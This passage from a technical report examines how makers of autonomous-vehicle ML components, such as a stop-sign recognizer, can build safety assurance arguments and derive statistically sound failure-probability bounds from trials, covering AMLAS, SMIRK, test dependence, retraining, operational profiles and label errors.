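AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, instead divides the argument into six stages that follow the order in which engineers build a model. The stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for its part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, criticize the Adelard templates for giving no guidance on how to connect the argument to development work. AMLAS is better in this respect because it specifies which documents each activity should produce.

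*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK's operating domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Although this domain is about as simple as possible, the case required 34 items of evidence.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 recognizer then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and an anomaly detector rejects the image if it is too different from the training data. If the result also passes a check for physical plausibility, the car brakes. Borg and colleagues tested the recognizer on 208,884 simulated images that they had not used to develop it.

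| Requirement | Limit | Recognizer alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The recognizer alone produced too many false positives, so it needed the anomaly detector. But the detector also rejected real pedestrians, increasing the misses within 50 meters from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, it rejected 2,762 pedestrians whom the recognizer had found, and 2,546 of them were men. The share of men missed rose from 0.1% to 3.8%, while the share of women missed stayed at about 0.1%.

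Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but they give two different limits for the requirement on five-frame sequences. The list of requirements allows more than one miss in up to 1% of sequences, while the table of results allows it in up to 3%. The complete component misses more than once in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit.

The overall results also conceal a weakness with partly hidden pedestrians. The component missed 226 of 1,031 (22%), but this hardly affected the total because such pedestrians appeared in only 0.5% of the images. If a third of the pedestrians encountered in use were partly hidden, these misses alone would amount to about 7% of all pedestrians.

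In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and prevented a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters from the car. In the scenarios without a pedestrian, SMIRK did not brake for any of the cones, cylinders and other shapes. These are good results for a demonstration, but 25 scripted scenarios cannot establish a low failure probability.

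AMLAS does not aim to establish a recognizer's reliability. Paterson and colleagues distinguish assuring safety from making claims about reliability, and none of the six stages involves calculating a failure probability with a stated confidence. A maker could use AMLAS to build the subcase on data, process and tools, but would still need something like the Adelard structure for the reliability claim.

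### Meeting a target and reducing risk further

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-branch structure from the Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany. One branch is an argument that the component meets a numerical target, and the other is an argument that the developers have reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. The second branch matters most when the target is lenient. For example, a warning system that fails often may still be better than none, but its makers should still fix the faults they easily can.

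Kläs and colleagues disagree with Bloomfield and colleagues about development evidence. In the Fraunhofer structure, evidence that a component has reached its target has to come from specification, testing and operation. Careful construction and analysis help the component reach the target but do not count as evidence that it has. In the Adelard structure, development evidence can affect the assessor's prior and so reduce the testing needed. The Fraunhofer approach is easier to defend if the maker can run enough trials, since nobody has to express the quality of a training process as a probability. If trials are scarce, however, the maker gets no numerical benefit from good development work.

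The Fraunhofer structure also includes problems with the data in the calculation. Its example is a stop-sign recognizer with a target of at most 2 misses in 1,000 images, to be met with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images with perfect labels, the recognizer may miss fewer than 149 signs. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the limit falls to fewer than 64. With both wrong labels and use outside the operating domain, the bound on the failure probability becomes

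p ≤ (q + e)(1 − s) + s

where q is the upper bound from the test, e is the share of wrong labels and s is the share of use outside the domain. The formula assumes the worst: every wrong label hides a miss, and the recognizer always fails outside its domain.

The maker in this report's example may miss only 1 sign in 1,000, and the same label error rate would use up that whole allowance. Even a perfect result in an unlimited trial would leave no margin for use outside the domain. The maker would first have to improve its labels or show that most labeling mistakes do not hide misses.

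The Liverpool templates, by Dong and colleagues, use the same notation and blocks as Adelard's but begin with the whole vehicle. Their hazard study and fault tree produce the target for the recognizer. Their formula for the failure probability requires sub-claims about which inputs the recognizer gets wrong and how often those inputs occur in use, so the operational profile becomes an explicit part of the argument.

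### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

A carmaker also has to consider ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. It covers the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and periodic re-evaluation after release. An annex provides an example structure. The document does not set detailed requirements for every product, because the applications vary so much and the technology is changing quickly. A carmaker that follows it therefore still has to choose and defend its own division of the claim.

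The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two earlier projects to replace it. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered two projects for full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. The 2024 specification remains the published version until these standards appear.

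### A data flaw can affect both branches

The two branches of the Adelard structure can seem to confirm each other when both contain the same mistake. Suppose the maker's labeling instructions tell staff to ignore badly faded signs. During training, the model learns to treat those signs as background. During the road trial, staff follow the same instructions, so they do not count an approach to a badly faded sign as a demand or the recognizer's failure to detect it as a failure. The development records and the trial results both look good, although the recognizer misses every badly faded sign.

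A shared flaw can greatly increase the chance that both branches mislead the assessor. If each branch has a 10% chance of being misleading and the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each branch's 10%, that chance rises to just over 5%.

SMIRK has this problem because its training images, verification images and braking tests all come from the same simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that the scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, and that nothing appears in them unless it is scripted. They kept the simulator's child figures out of the development data, and the component then detected 99.4% of the children within 80 meters. This is some evidence that it can recognize unfamiliar figures, but those figures came from the same simulator.

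The separate subcase on data partly answers this objection, since a flaw found there should reduce confidence in both branches. This works only if the subcase covers the labels in the trials as well as the training data. AMLAS requires developers to keep verification data independent of training, which prevents some mistakes but not a shared error in labeling instructions. The maker could better guard against such an error by getting its ground truth for the road trial from a different source, such as a survey team that records every stop sign on the route. If the recognizer still performed well, the agreement between development and trial evidence would be stronger support for its reliability.

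### Measures from different environments are hard to combine

The four environments tend to produce different measures. Testing in the generic environment may give an mAP, in the development environment a recall per image, and in the real environment a number of takeovers per million miles. No general formula converts these into one failure probability per approach. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is a key challenge for their structure.

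The maker can avoid part of the difficulty by using the same measure wherever possible. It can count missed approaches in simulation, in recorded drives and on the road, with the same definition of a late report. The results would still need correction for differences between the environments, but they would all be failure rates for the same event.

ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project that began in June 2026, may provide better guidance. Paterson and colleagues also consider how to define precise measures for safety requirements an open question, so the problem is not specific to the Adelard templates.

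### A tidy tree can hide a missing side claim

A diagram in which every claim has evidence beneath it can look complete even if an important step has no support. The Adelard templates often leave out side claims to save space, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that a real case would have to state and justify them. A maker who copies the diagrams without reading the text could easily miss this requirement.

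The worked example for AMLAS shows how such a step can weaken a requirement. It requires a recognizer to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 meters. For testing, Paterson and colleagues replace this and two other requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A recognizer could find the sign in 90% of frames, with perfectly placed boxes and no false alarms, and report nothing in the other 10%. Its average precision would be 0.90, so it would pass the test, but it would miss the sign in twice as many frames as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the substitute satisfies the original requirements, and their template has a place for this claim. But a developer could fill that place with a brief statement of expert approval, and the diagram would be complete even though the threshold was unsafe.

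One remedy is to make each step deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, 2020) recommends this, along with explicitly assessing how strongly the evidence supports each claim and its counterclaims. To get from "the stop-sign recognizer performed well in the road trial" to "it will perform well in use", the maker would have to add premises, for example that the trial approaches were a fair sample of those in use, that staff scored them correctly and that the software has not changed since.

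These premises could still be false, but a reviewer can now see them and ask for evidence. The argument also becomes larger, which may be a serious burden when even SMIRK's simple country road required 34 items of evidence. If the maker cannot treat every step so strictly, it should prioritize the step from trial results to real use and the step that combines development evidence with trials, because an error in either could invalidate the failure probability.

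## Working out what a count of failures in trials supports

A road trial counts how many times the vehicle approached a stop sign and how many of those signs the recognizer missed. The maker can convert these counts into an upper bound on the failure probability if each approach is an independent random draw from real use and the recognizer stays the same throughout. The maker needs to check separately whether the trial resembles real use. The way it runs the trial can by itself break the assumptions of independence and an unchanged recognizer.

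### Trials without a miss

If the recognizer misses a share p of all signs, it finds any one sign with probability 1 − p and n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker needs enough approaches that a recognizer exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

It therefore needs 2,995 approaches without a miss. A worse recognizer would have an even smaller chance of getting through them.

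For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The number of trials is therefore about 3/p, so n trials without a failure support a bound of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the recognizer had found all 200 signs in the maker's first test, the rule would have given a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 15 times too high. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

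### Trials with misses

A miss does not sink the claim, but it makes the trial longer. With k misses in n approaches, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n approaches are misses. When k = 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains. For larger k the equation has no simple solution, but any statistics program can solve it. To support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 approaches, the maker needs about 4,740 approaches if one is a miss, 6,290 if two are and 16,960 if ten are. Even with ten misses, the miss rate in the trial can be no higher than about 1 in 1,700, which is clearly better than the limit.

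A trial that allows no misses is the shortest, but good recognizers often fail it. A recognizer that misses only 1 sign in 10,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 2,995 approaches. If the maker plans 6,294 approaches and allows up to two misses, the same recognizer has a 97% chance of passing. A recognizer only twice as good as required will probably fail under either plan, so the maker should aim for a miss rate well below the limit.

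### What the 95% means

If a test is designed to give 95% confidence that a recognizer's failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000, a recognizer with a higher failure probability has at most a 5% chance of passing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives this as the usual meaning of classical confidence. The chance that a recognizer that has passed meets the bound is a different figure, and it can be far below 95%.

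Suppose 1,000 recognizers take the test of 2,995 approaches. Of these, 900 miss slightly more than 1 sign in 1,000, and 100 miss only 1 in 100,000. About 45 of the poor ones will pass by luck, along with about 97 of the good ones, so nearly a third of the recognizers that pass will violate the claim. If only 100 of the 1,000 were poor, fewer than 1 in 100 of those that passed would violate it. The probability that a recognizer that passed violates the claim therefore depends on the assessor's prior. If she has good grounds for that prior, it can also reduce the number of trials needed.

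The bound is not an estimate of the failure probability. A recognizer that misses 1 sign in 10,000 and one that misses 1 in 10 million will both probably complete the trial without a miss, so we cannot distinguish them from the result.

### How many approaches each bound needs

The table shows how many approaches without a miss are needed for 95% confidence, and how long one test vehicle would take to complete them at 100 approaches a day.

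| Bound | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Time on the road with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 820 years |

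The stop-sign claim is within easy reach of one vehicle. A claim 100 times stricter would need a fleet.

### The classic results on the limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 showed that some requirements are far too strict for any such trial to confirm. Rules for airliners required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could show that software met this requirement. They did not think the requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

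They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Her probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so she should give even odds that it will fail within the next t₀ hours. To give even odds that it will run for another billion hours without failing, she would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. By the same reasoning, the maker of the stop-sign recognizer, knowing only that it has handled 2,995 approaches without a miss, should give even odds of a miss in the next 2,995.

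Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years for a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

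The best-known calculation for cars is in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which concluded that existing fleets of autonomous vehicles would have to drive for tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety. Its most quoted figure applies the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use the 275-million-mile figure as their point of comparison in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

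By the end of June 2026, vehicles belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered almost that distance, 271 million miles, without a human driver, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This does not complete RAND's test, because the record includes at least one death. *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was hit by an oncoming car. The death counts even if the Waymo vehicle did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths for which the driver was not to blame. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

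Waymo also collected most of these miles while carrying passengers, so its record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's argument that a company could not drive that far before releasing its vehicles.

Estimating the rate of a common event takes far fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate amounts to about 64 crashes, which is enough to put the 95% upper bound near 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate.

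### What is feasible for a single component

The stop-sign claim is easier to test than a claim about a whole vehicle because its fault tree splits it into claims that can be tested separately. The maker will accept at most 1 collision in 1 million approaches, and demonstrating that directly would take 3 million approaches without a collision. The recognizer may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, which takes 2,995 approaches without a failure to demonstrate. The maker also needs evidence for the map, the brakes and the behavior of crossing traffic.

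Zhao and Robu's team likewise found a bound of 1 in 1,000 feasible for a less critical vehicle, such as an inspection robot on an offshore rig. Nuclear engineers work with stricter figures. Salako and Zhao cite a protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, whose target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Showing at 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

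A less famous table in Butler and Finelli's paper supports this distinction. They kept the time per test at 0.1 seconds and the target at the same one in a billion, and varied how often the system receives an input in real use.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
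| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that acts rarely needs a less strict bound per demand for the same failure rate per hour. If testers can also run its demands in quick succession, they can cover years of use in days. Butler and Finelli warned that the table was optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking whether an answer is correct can take longer still.

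A stop-sign recognizer suits this kind of testing because a vehicle may meet only five signs a day and a computer can replay a recorded approach quickly. An approach at 50 km/h leaves about 29 frames in which to find the sign, and the slowest of the YOLO26 models takes 11.8 milliseconds per frame, or about a third of a second for the whole approach. One graphics processor could therefore replay 2,995 approaches in 17 minutes and 3 million in 12 days. Until the recognizer reports the sign, the recording also shows what the camera would have seen on the road, because the vehicle doesn't brake for the sign before then.

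Each independent demand still needs its own recording, since replaying the same 3,000 approaches ten times only repeats the same results. If 10,000 customers' cars each recorded five approaches a day, they would collect 3 million recordings in two months. But someone must check whether each recording contains a stop sign, without relying on the recognizer. At 30 seconds per recording, that would take 25,000 hours.

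In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and describe the same shift. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the limit was often how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. If the maker's labelers overlook 1 sign in 10,000, even a perfect score on 3 million recordings cannot support a bound of 1 in 1 million. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a claim others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed limit of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

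### Approaches that are not independent

Suppose a test vehicle drives the same route every day and passes the same 100 signs 30 times each, and the recognizer makes no misses in the 3,000 approaches. If its success depends mainly on the sign, such as how faded it is or what stands behind it, the maker has effectively tested 100 demands. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a miss is then about 1 in 34 instead of 1 in 1,000.

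Salako and Zhao calculate the effect of such dependence with a simple model, in which x is the failure probability and λ is the chance that a failure is followed directly by another. If λ = x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do successes. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table applies this formula to a recognizer exactly at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000.

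| Chance that one miss follows another | Chance of 2,995 approaches without a miss | Approaches needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 5% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 90% | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 100% | 99.9% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the recognizer misses either every sign in the trial or none, so the maker learns nothing from the approaches after the first.

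An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, ask how confident she can be if she only suspects that trials are positively correlated. In one example, she starts 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and she wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If she is certain that the trials are independent, every success raises her confidence. If she has any doubt about their independence, the lowest confidence consistent with her beliefs rises at first, then falls toward zero as the successes continue.

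This happens because she would also see a very long perfect record if the tests were too easy or the testers failed to notice errors. A few isolated failures can even leave her more confident than none would, since they show that the trial can reveal failures. Each extra failure still adds to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more.

The fall to zero depends on a worst case that assigns all of the assessor's doubt to perfect correlation, which is hard to believe of a trial with thousands of different signs in different towns. But the explanations behind it are realistic, and the maker can test for them. It can group the misses by sign, day and weather to see whether they cluster, and count only one randomly chosen approach to each sign. It can also slip recordings of known misses into the scoring material to see whether staff notice them.

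### A recognizer that changes during the trial

When a maker repairs a fault found in a trial, only the trials run after the repair are direct evidence about the new version. Suppose the recognizer misses a sign on approach 1,500, the maker retrains it, and the new version completes 1,500 more approaches without a miss. Those later approaches support a bound of 1 in 500. Reporting one miss in 3,000, or none in 3,000 because the problem has been fixed, would count trials of the old version as trials of the new one.

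Littlewood and Strigini explain that the old results do not carry over to a repaired version because the repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network makes this concern more serious, because it can alter weights throughout the network. A version that has learned to find faded signs might miss some signs that the previous version found.

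Reliability growth models are meant to use the whole history. They fit a curve to the times between successive failures and extrapolate to the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini show the method on test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken 70 times as long. Returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. These models also usually assume that repairs work, which is what needs to be shown.

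Zhao and Robu's team suggest that a constant failure rate may be a reasonable approximation despite updates if a simple safety subsystem without machine learning prevents most accidents and developers leave it unchanged. Updates to the rest of the system may then hardly change the vehicle's overall accident rate. This reasoning could apply to a record like Waymo's, built up over many software versions, but not to a claim about the recognizer itself. To support that claim, the maker should freeze the software before the trial and restart the count after any change.

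### Choosing a model by its test results

Recordings make it easy to test a new version on every approach collected so far, but also to use the same test too often. Suppose the maker trains 20 candidate models, tests them all on 2,995 recorded approaches and selects one that missed no signs. If each candidate's true miss rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are also independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same signs, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be well above the 5% that the maker would report.

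Using the test to repair the model is worse. If the maker adds the approaches on which the recognizer missed a sign to the training data and runs the test again, the recognizer may find those signs because it was trained on them, and the new result is then little evidence of how well it finds other signs of the same kind. Smaller decisions, such as using the test results to choose a score threshold, can leak information from the test in the same way.

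The safest remedy is to keep a set of recordings sealed, use it once on the final model, and collect new recordings if that model fails. Alternatively, the maker can fix all 20 candidates before the test and allow each a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. The chance that any of them passes wrongly is then at most 5%, even if their results are related. Each candidate has to complete 5,989 approaches without a miss, twice the original number. This correction doesn't work if the maker designs later candidates after seeing how earlier ones did, as developers usually do.

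### Stopping when the results look good

A maker with a fixed model and fresh data can still go wrong by deciding when to stop as the results come in. Suppose it plans 2,995 approaches and gets one miss. It extends the trial to 4,742, the number required with one miss, and after a second miss it extends again to 6,294. Each requirement is correct for a trial planned at that length. But a recognizer exactly at the limit now has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, another 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third, or 9.4% in total. The true confidence is therefore about 91%, not 95%. If the maker were willing to extend the trial indefinitely, such a recognizer would be certain to pass eventually.

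The final count doesn't reveal the problem, since two misses in 6,294 approaches look the same whether or not the maker planned a trial of that length. A reviewer needs to see a dated test plan that states the number of approaches and the permitted misses. If the maker wants to be able to extend the trial, it can divide the 5% among the stages. With three stages and equal shares, the first would require 4,093 approaches without a miss.

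A trial that stops early because of a bad result is less of a concern, as long as the maker reports the trial. If the maker abandons three trials after early misses and publishes only the fourth, it has again given the recognizer several chances to pass.

### Testing by scenario

Many developers of autonomous vehicles prefer scenario-based testing, in which engineers select situations they expect to be difficult and run them on a track or, more often, in a simulator. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical language for describing such scenarios, gives the usual argument for this approach. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle fails less often than a human driver would take almost 8 billion kilometers of ordinary driving, whereas engineers can use scenarios to test critical situations directly.

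Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenario-based testing offers no sound rule for when to stop. Developers often stop once they have covered a certain share of the possible combinations of speed, weather and other conditions. But that share depends on how finely they divide each condition, and even full coverage does not give the probability of a failure in use. To work out that probability, they would also need the operational profile.

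The 2025 paper also argues that selected scenarios are not always better for finding faults. Suppose the recognizer misses 1 in 10 signs at roadworks and none elsewhere, and the maker can run 200 tests. It can divide them equally among 20 kinds of approach, one of which is roadworks, or draw them at random from real use. Which method is more likely to find the fault depends on how common roadworks are.

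| Roadworks as a share of approaches | Chance of finding the fault with equal scenarios | Chance with random approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 18% |
| 20% | 65% | 98% |

Testing each scenario equally is better for a rare situation, and testing random approaches is better for a common one. Random testing also tends to find the faults that cause the most failures in use. A developer could repair many faults found in unusual scenarios and hardly change the failure probability.

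Supporters of scenario testing can answer that it can account for probability. In importance sampling, engineers test difficult cases more often and weight each result to correct for this. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and their coauthors accept the method but point out that existing studies mostly apply it to particular kinds of scenario, not to a whole operating domain. Salako and Muhammad, who cite the 2025 argument, add that such approaches typically require validated simulation models, detailed failure data or a complete prior.

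The maker of the stop-sign recognizer can use both kinds of test if it runs the difficult scenarios first, repairs the faults they reveal, freezes the model and only then counts misses on randomly chosen approaches. If the maker finds another fault in a later scenario test and retrains the model, it will need to test it on 2,995 new approaches.

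## Checking and correcting for differences between trials and use

A trial of 2,995 approaches without a miss supports the 1-in-1,000 bound only if those approaches are a fair sample of real use. Trials rarely meet that condition. Test drivers may prefer dry days, customers take their vehicles to places the maker never planned for, and the people who label recordings overlook signs. The maker can correct for some of these differences by calculation if it knows how large they are.

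### Reweighting results by the operational profile

Suppose the recognizer misses 8% of signs in rain at night and 0.02% in all other conditions. Its overall failure probability is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

p = w × 0.08 + (1 − w) × 0.0002

Here w is the share of approaches in night rain. For a customer with a w of 1%, p is 0.1%, which only just meets the bound. A customer that makes night deliveries in a rainy city might have a w of 10%, and p is then 0.8%, eight times the bound, although both vehicles use the same model.

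With more than two conditions, the maker multiplies each condition's miss rate by its share of use and adds the results. This sum is a coarse version of the integral that Dong and colleagues use, with a few broad conditions in place of individual inputs.

The same arithmetic can reconcile test results that seem to conflict. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by reweighting their cat and dog results to match that ratio.

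Reweighting works badly if the trial included few examples of a condition that matters. A random trial of 3,000 approaches for the first customer would include only about 30 in night rain. Even if an improved recognizer found all 30 signs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate in night rain would be 9.5%, which is almost useless to the second customer.

The maker could instead test the two conditions separately. If the recognizer had no misses in about 1,475 approaches in night rain and 4,427 in other conditions, the results would support the 1-in-1,000 bound for the second customer. (Each condition's bound has 97.5% confidence, so that both hold with at least 95%.) These tests take nearly twice the 2,995 approaches that a random sample of the second customer's driving would require, but the maker can reweight the results for other customers. For the first customer, they give a bound of 0.085%.

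### Building a profile

The shares can come from vehicle logs, weather records and maps. Estimating them is difficult because conditions occur in combination. If 10% of approaches are at night and 10% are in rain, 1% are in rain at night only if rain is equally common by day and by night. Otherwise the share could be anything from 0% to 10%, and the failure probability anything from 0.02% to 0.82%.

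Wiesbrock's method addresses this problem for large operating domains, using automatic train operation as an example. Engineers list the things a train can encounter and their properties, such as the weather, the track and the signals. They state how often each property occurs by itself and use simple functions to describe how some properties depend on others. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. This is much less work than specifying every probability by hand, and the engineers can recalculate the whole profile when they add a property.

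Reweighting corrects only the mix of listed conditions. If all the night rain in the trial was drizzle on well-lit streets, the measured miss rate may be wrong for steady rain on unlit streets, whatever weight the maker gives night rain. Wiesbrock stops dividing conditions when a "uniformity hypothesis" holds, roughly that the system performs equally well throughout each one. Finer divisions make this more plausible but leave fewer trials in each condition. Reweighting also gives no weight to a condition that nobody thought to sample.

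### Uncertainty in the profile

The share of night rain, w, is itself an estimate. If the first customer's log contains 200 approaches, two of them in night rain, the 95% upper bound on w is 3.1%. At that share the recognizer misses 0.27% of signs, so the bound on the failure probability nearly triples, even if the maker knows both miss rates exactly. With 200 night-rain approaches in a log of 20,000, the bound would still be 0.11%. Because the recognizer has almost no margin at w = 1%, the customer would have to log more than 40 million approaches to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and improving the recognizer in night rain would be far easier.

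In practice the miss rates are uncertain too, so the maker has to divide its 5% allowance for error among all the quantities it estimates.

An assessor who prefers a Bayesian approach needs a prior for the profile, and when the log is short, that prior strongly affects the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, therefore uses an "imprecise" model, which fixes only how many observations the prior is worth and allows every way of distributing them among the conditions. If the prior is worth two observations, the expected share of night rain in the 200-approach log lies between 2/202 and 4/202, and the expected failure probability lies between 0.10% and 0.18%. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but it is not a 95% bound.

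Profiles also change, such as when a customer opens a new route. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability in a condition as 1/(t + 2) after t tests without a failure, and multiplies it by the condition's share of use. Thirty successes in night rain give an estimate of 1/32. If night rain makes up 1% of use, it contributes 0.03% to the overall estimate. If its share rises to 10%, the maker needs 288 more successes to bring the contribution back to 0.03%. The paper compares testing until the estimated risk returns to its earlier level, which can require any number of new tests, with running a fixed number and letting the estimated risk fall gradually.

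### Use outside the operating domain

Some approaches will lie outside the operating domain. Kläs and colleagues take public streets in Germany as the domain for their stop-sign example. As cases outside it, they mention a car that crosses into France and German signs that get a new design. The maker cannot weight these cases by a measured miss rate, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the domain.

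The out-of-domain part of their formula comes from dividing all use into two parts. If s is the share of use outside the domain, then

p = P(miss inside) × (1 − s) + P(miss outside) × s.

The trial supplies an upper bound q on the miss rate inside. For the rate outside, they assume the worst possible value, which is 1. This gives

p ≤ q(1 − s) + s.

Their target of 0.002, at 99.99% confidence, allowed fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. If s is 0.0005, the trial has to support a stricter bound:

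q ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

That lowers the permitted number of misses to about 105.

The correction lengthens the trial more when the target is stricter. With a target of 0.001 and the same s, q has to be about 0.0005, so the maker needs almost 6,000 approaches without a miss, compared with 2,995 without the correction. If customers use the recognizer outside its domain on 1 approach in 1,000, no trial is long enough to show that it meets the target.

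Assuming that the recognizer always fails in France is pessimistic, since one trained in Germany would probably find many French stop signs. A maker that expects regular trips to France can add French roads to the domain and test there, replacing the assumed 100% failure rate with a measured one.

The value of s is harder to defend than that of q. Kläs and colleagues would estimate it from a fleet's past locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed, with help from experts who err on the pessimistic side. They let s increase over time because an unchanged model will be used in more and more new situations. A claim that is true when the vehicle goes on sale can therefore become false later.

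### Wrong labels

A miss in the trial can escape the count if the label is wrong. The most common way is simple: the labeler overlooks the sign, so nobody expects the recognizer to report one. If e is the share of wrong labels, then

P(miss) = P(miss that the trial counts) + P(miss that it does not count) ≤ q + e.

In the German example, an e of 0.001 and the correction for use outside the domain together lower q to about 0.0005, so the recognizer may miss only about 25 signs in 100,000.

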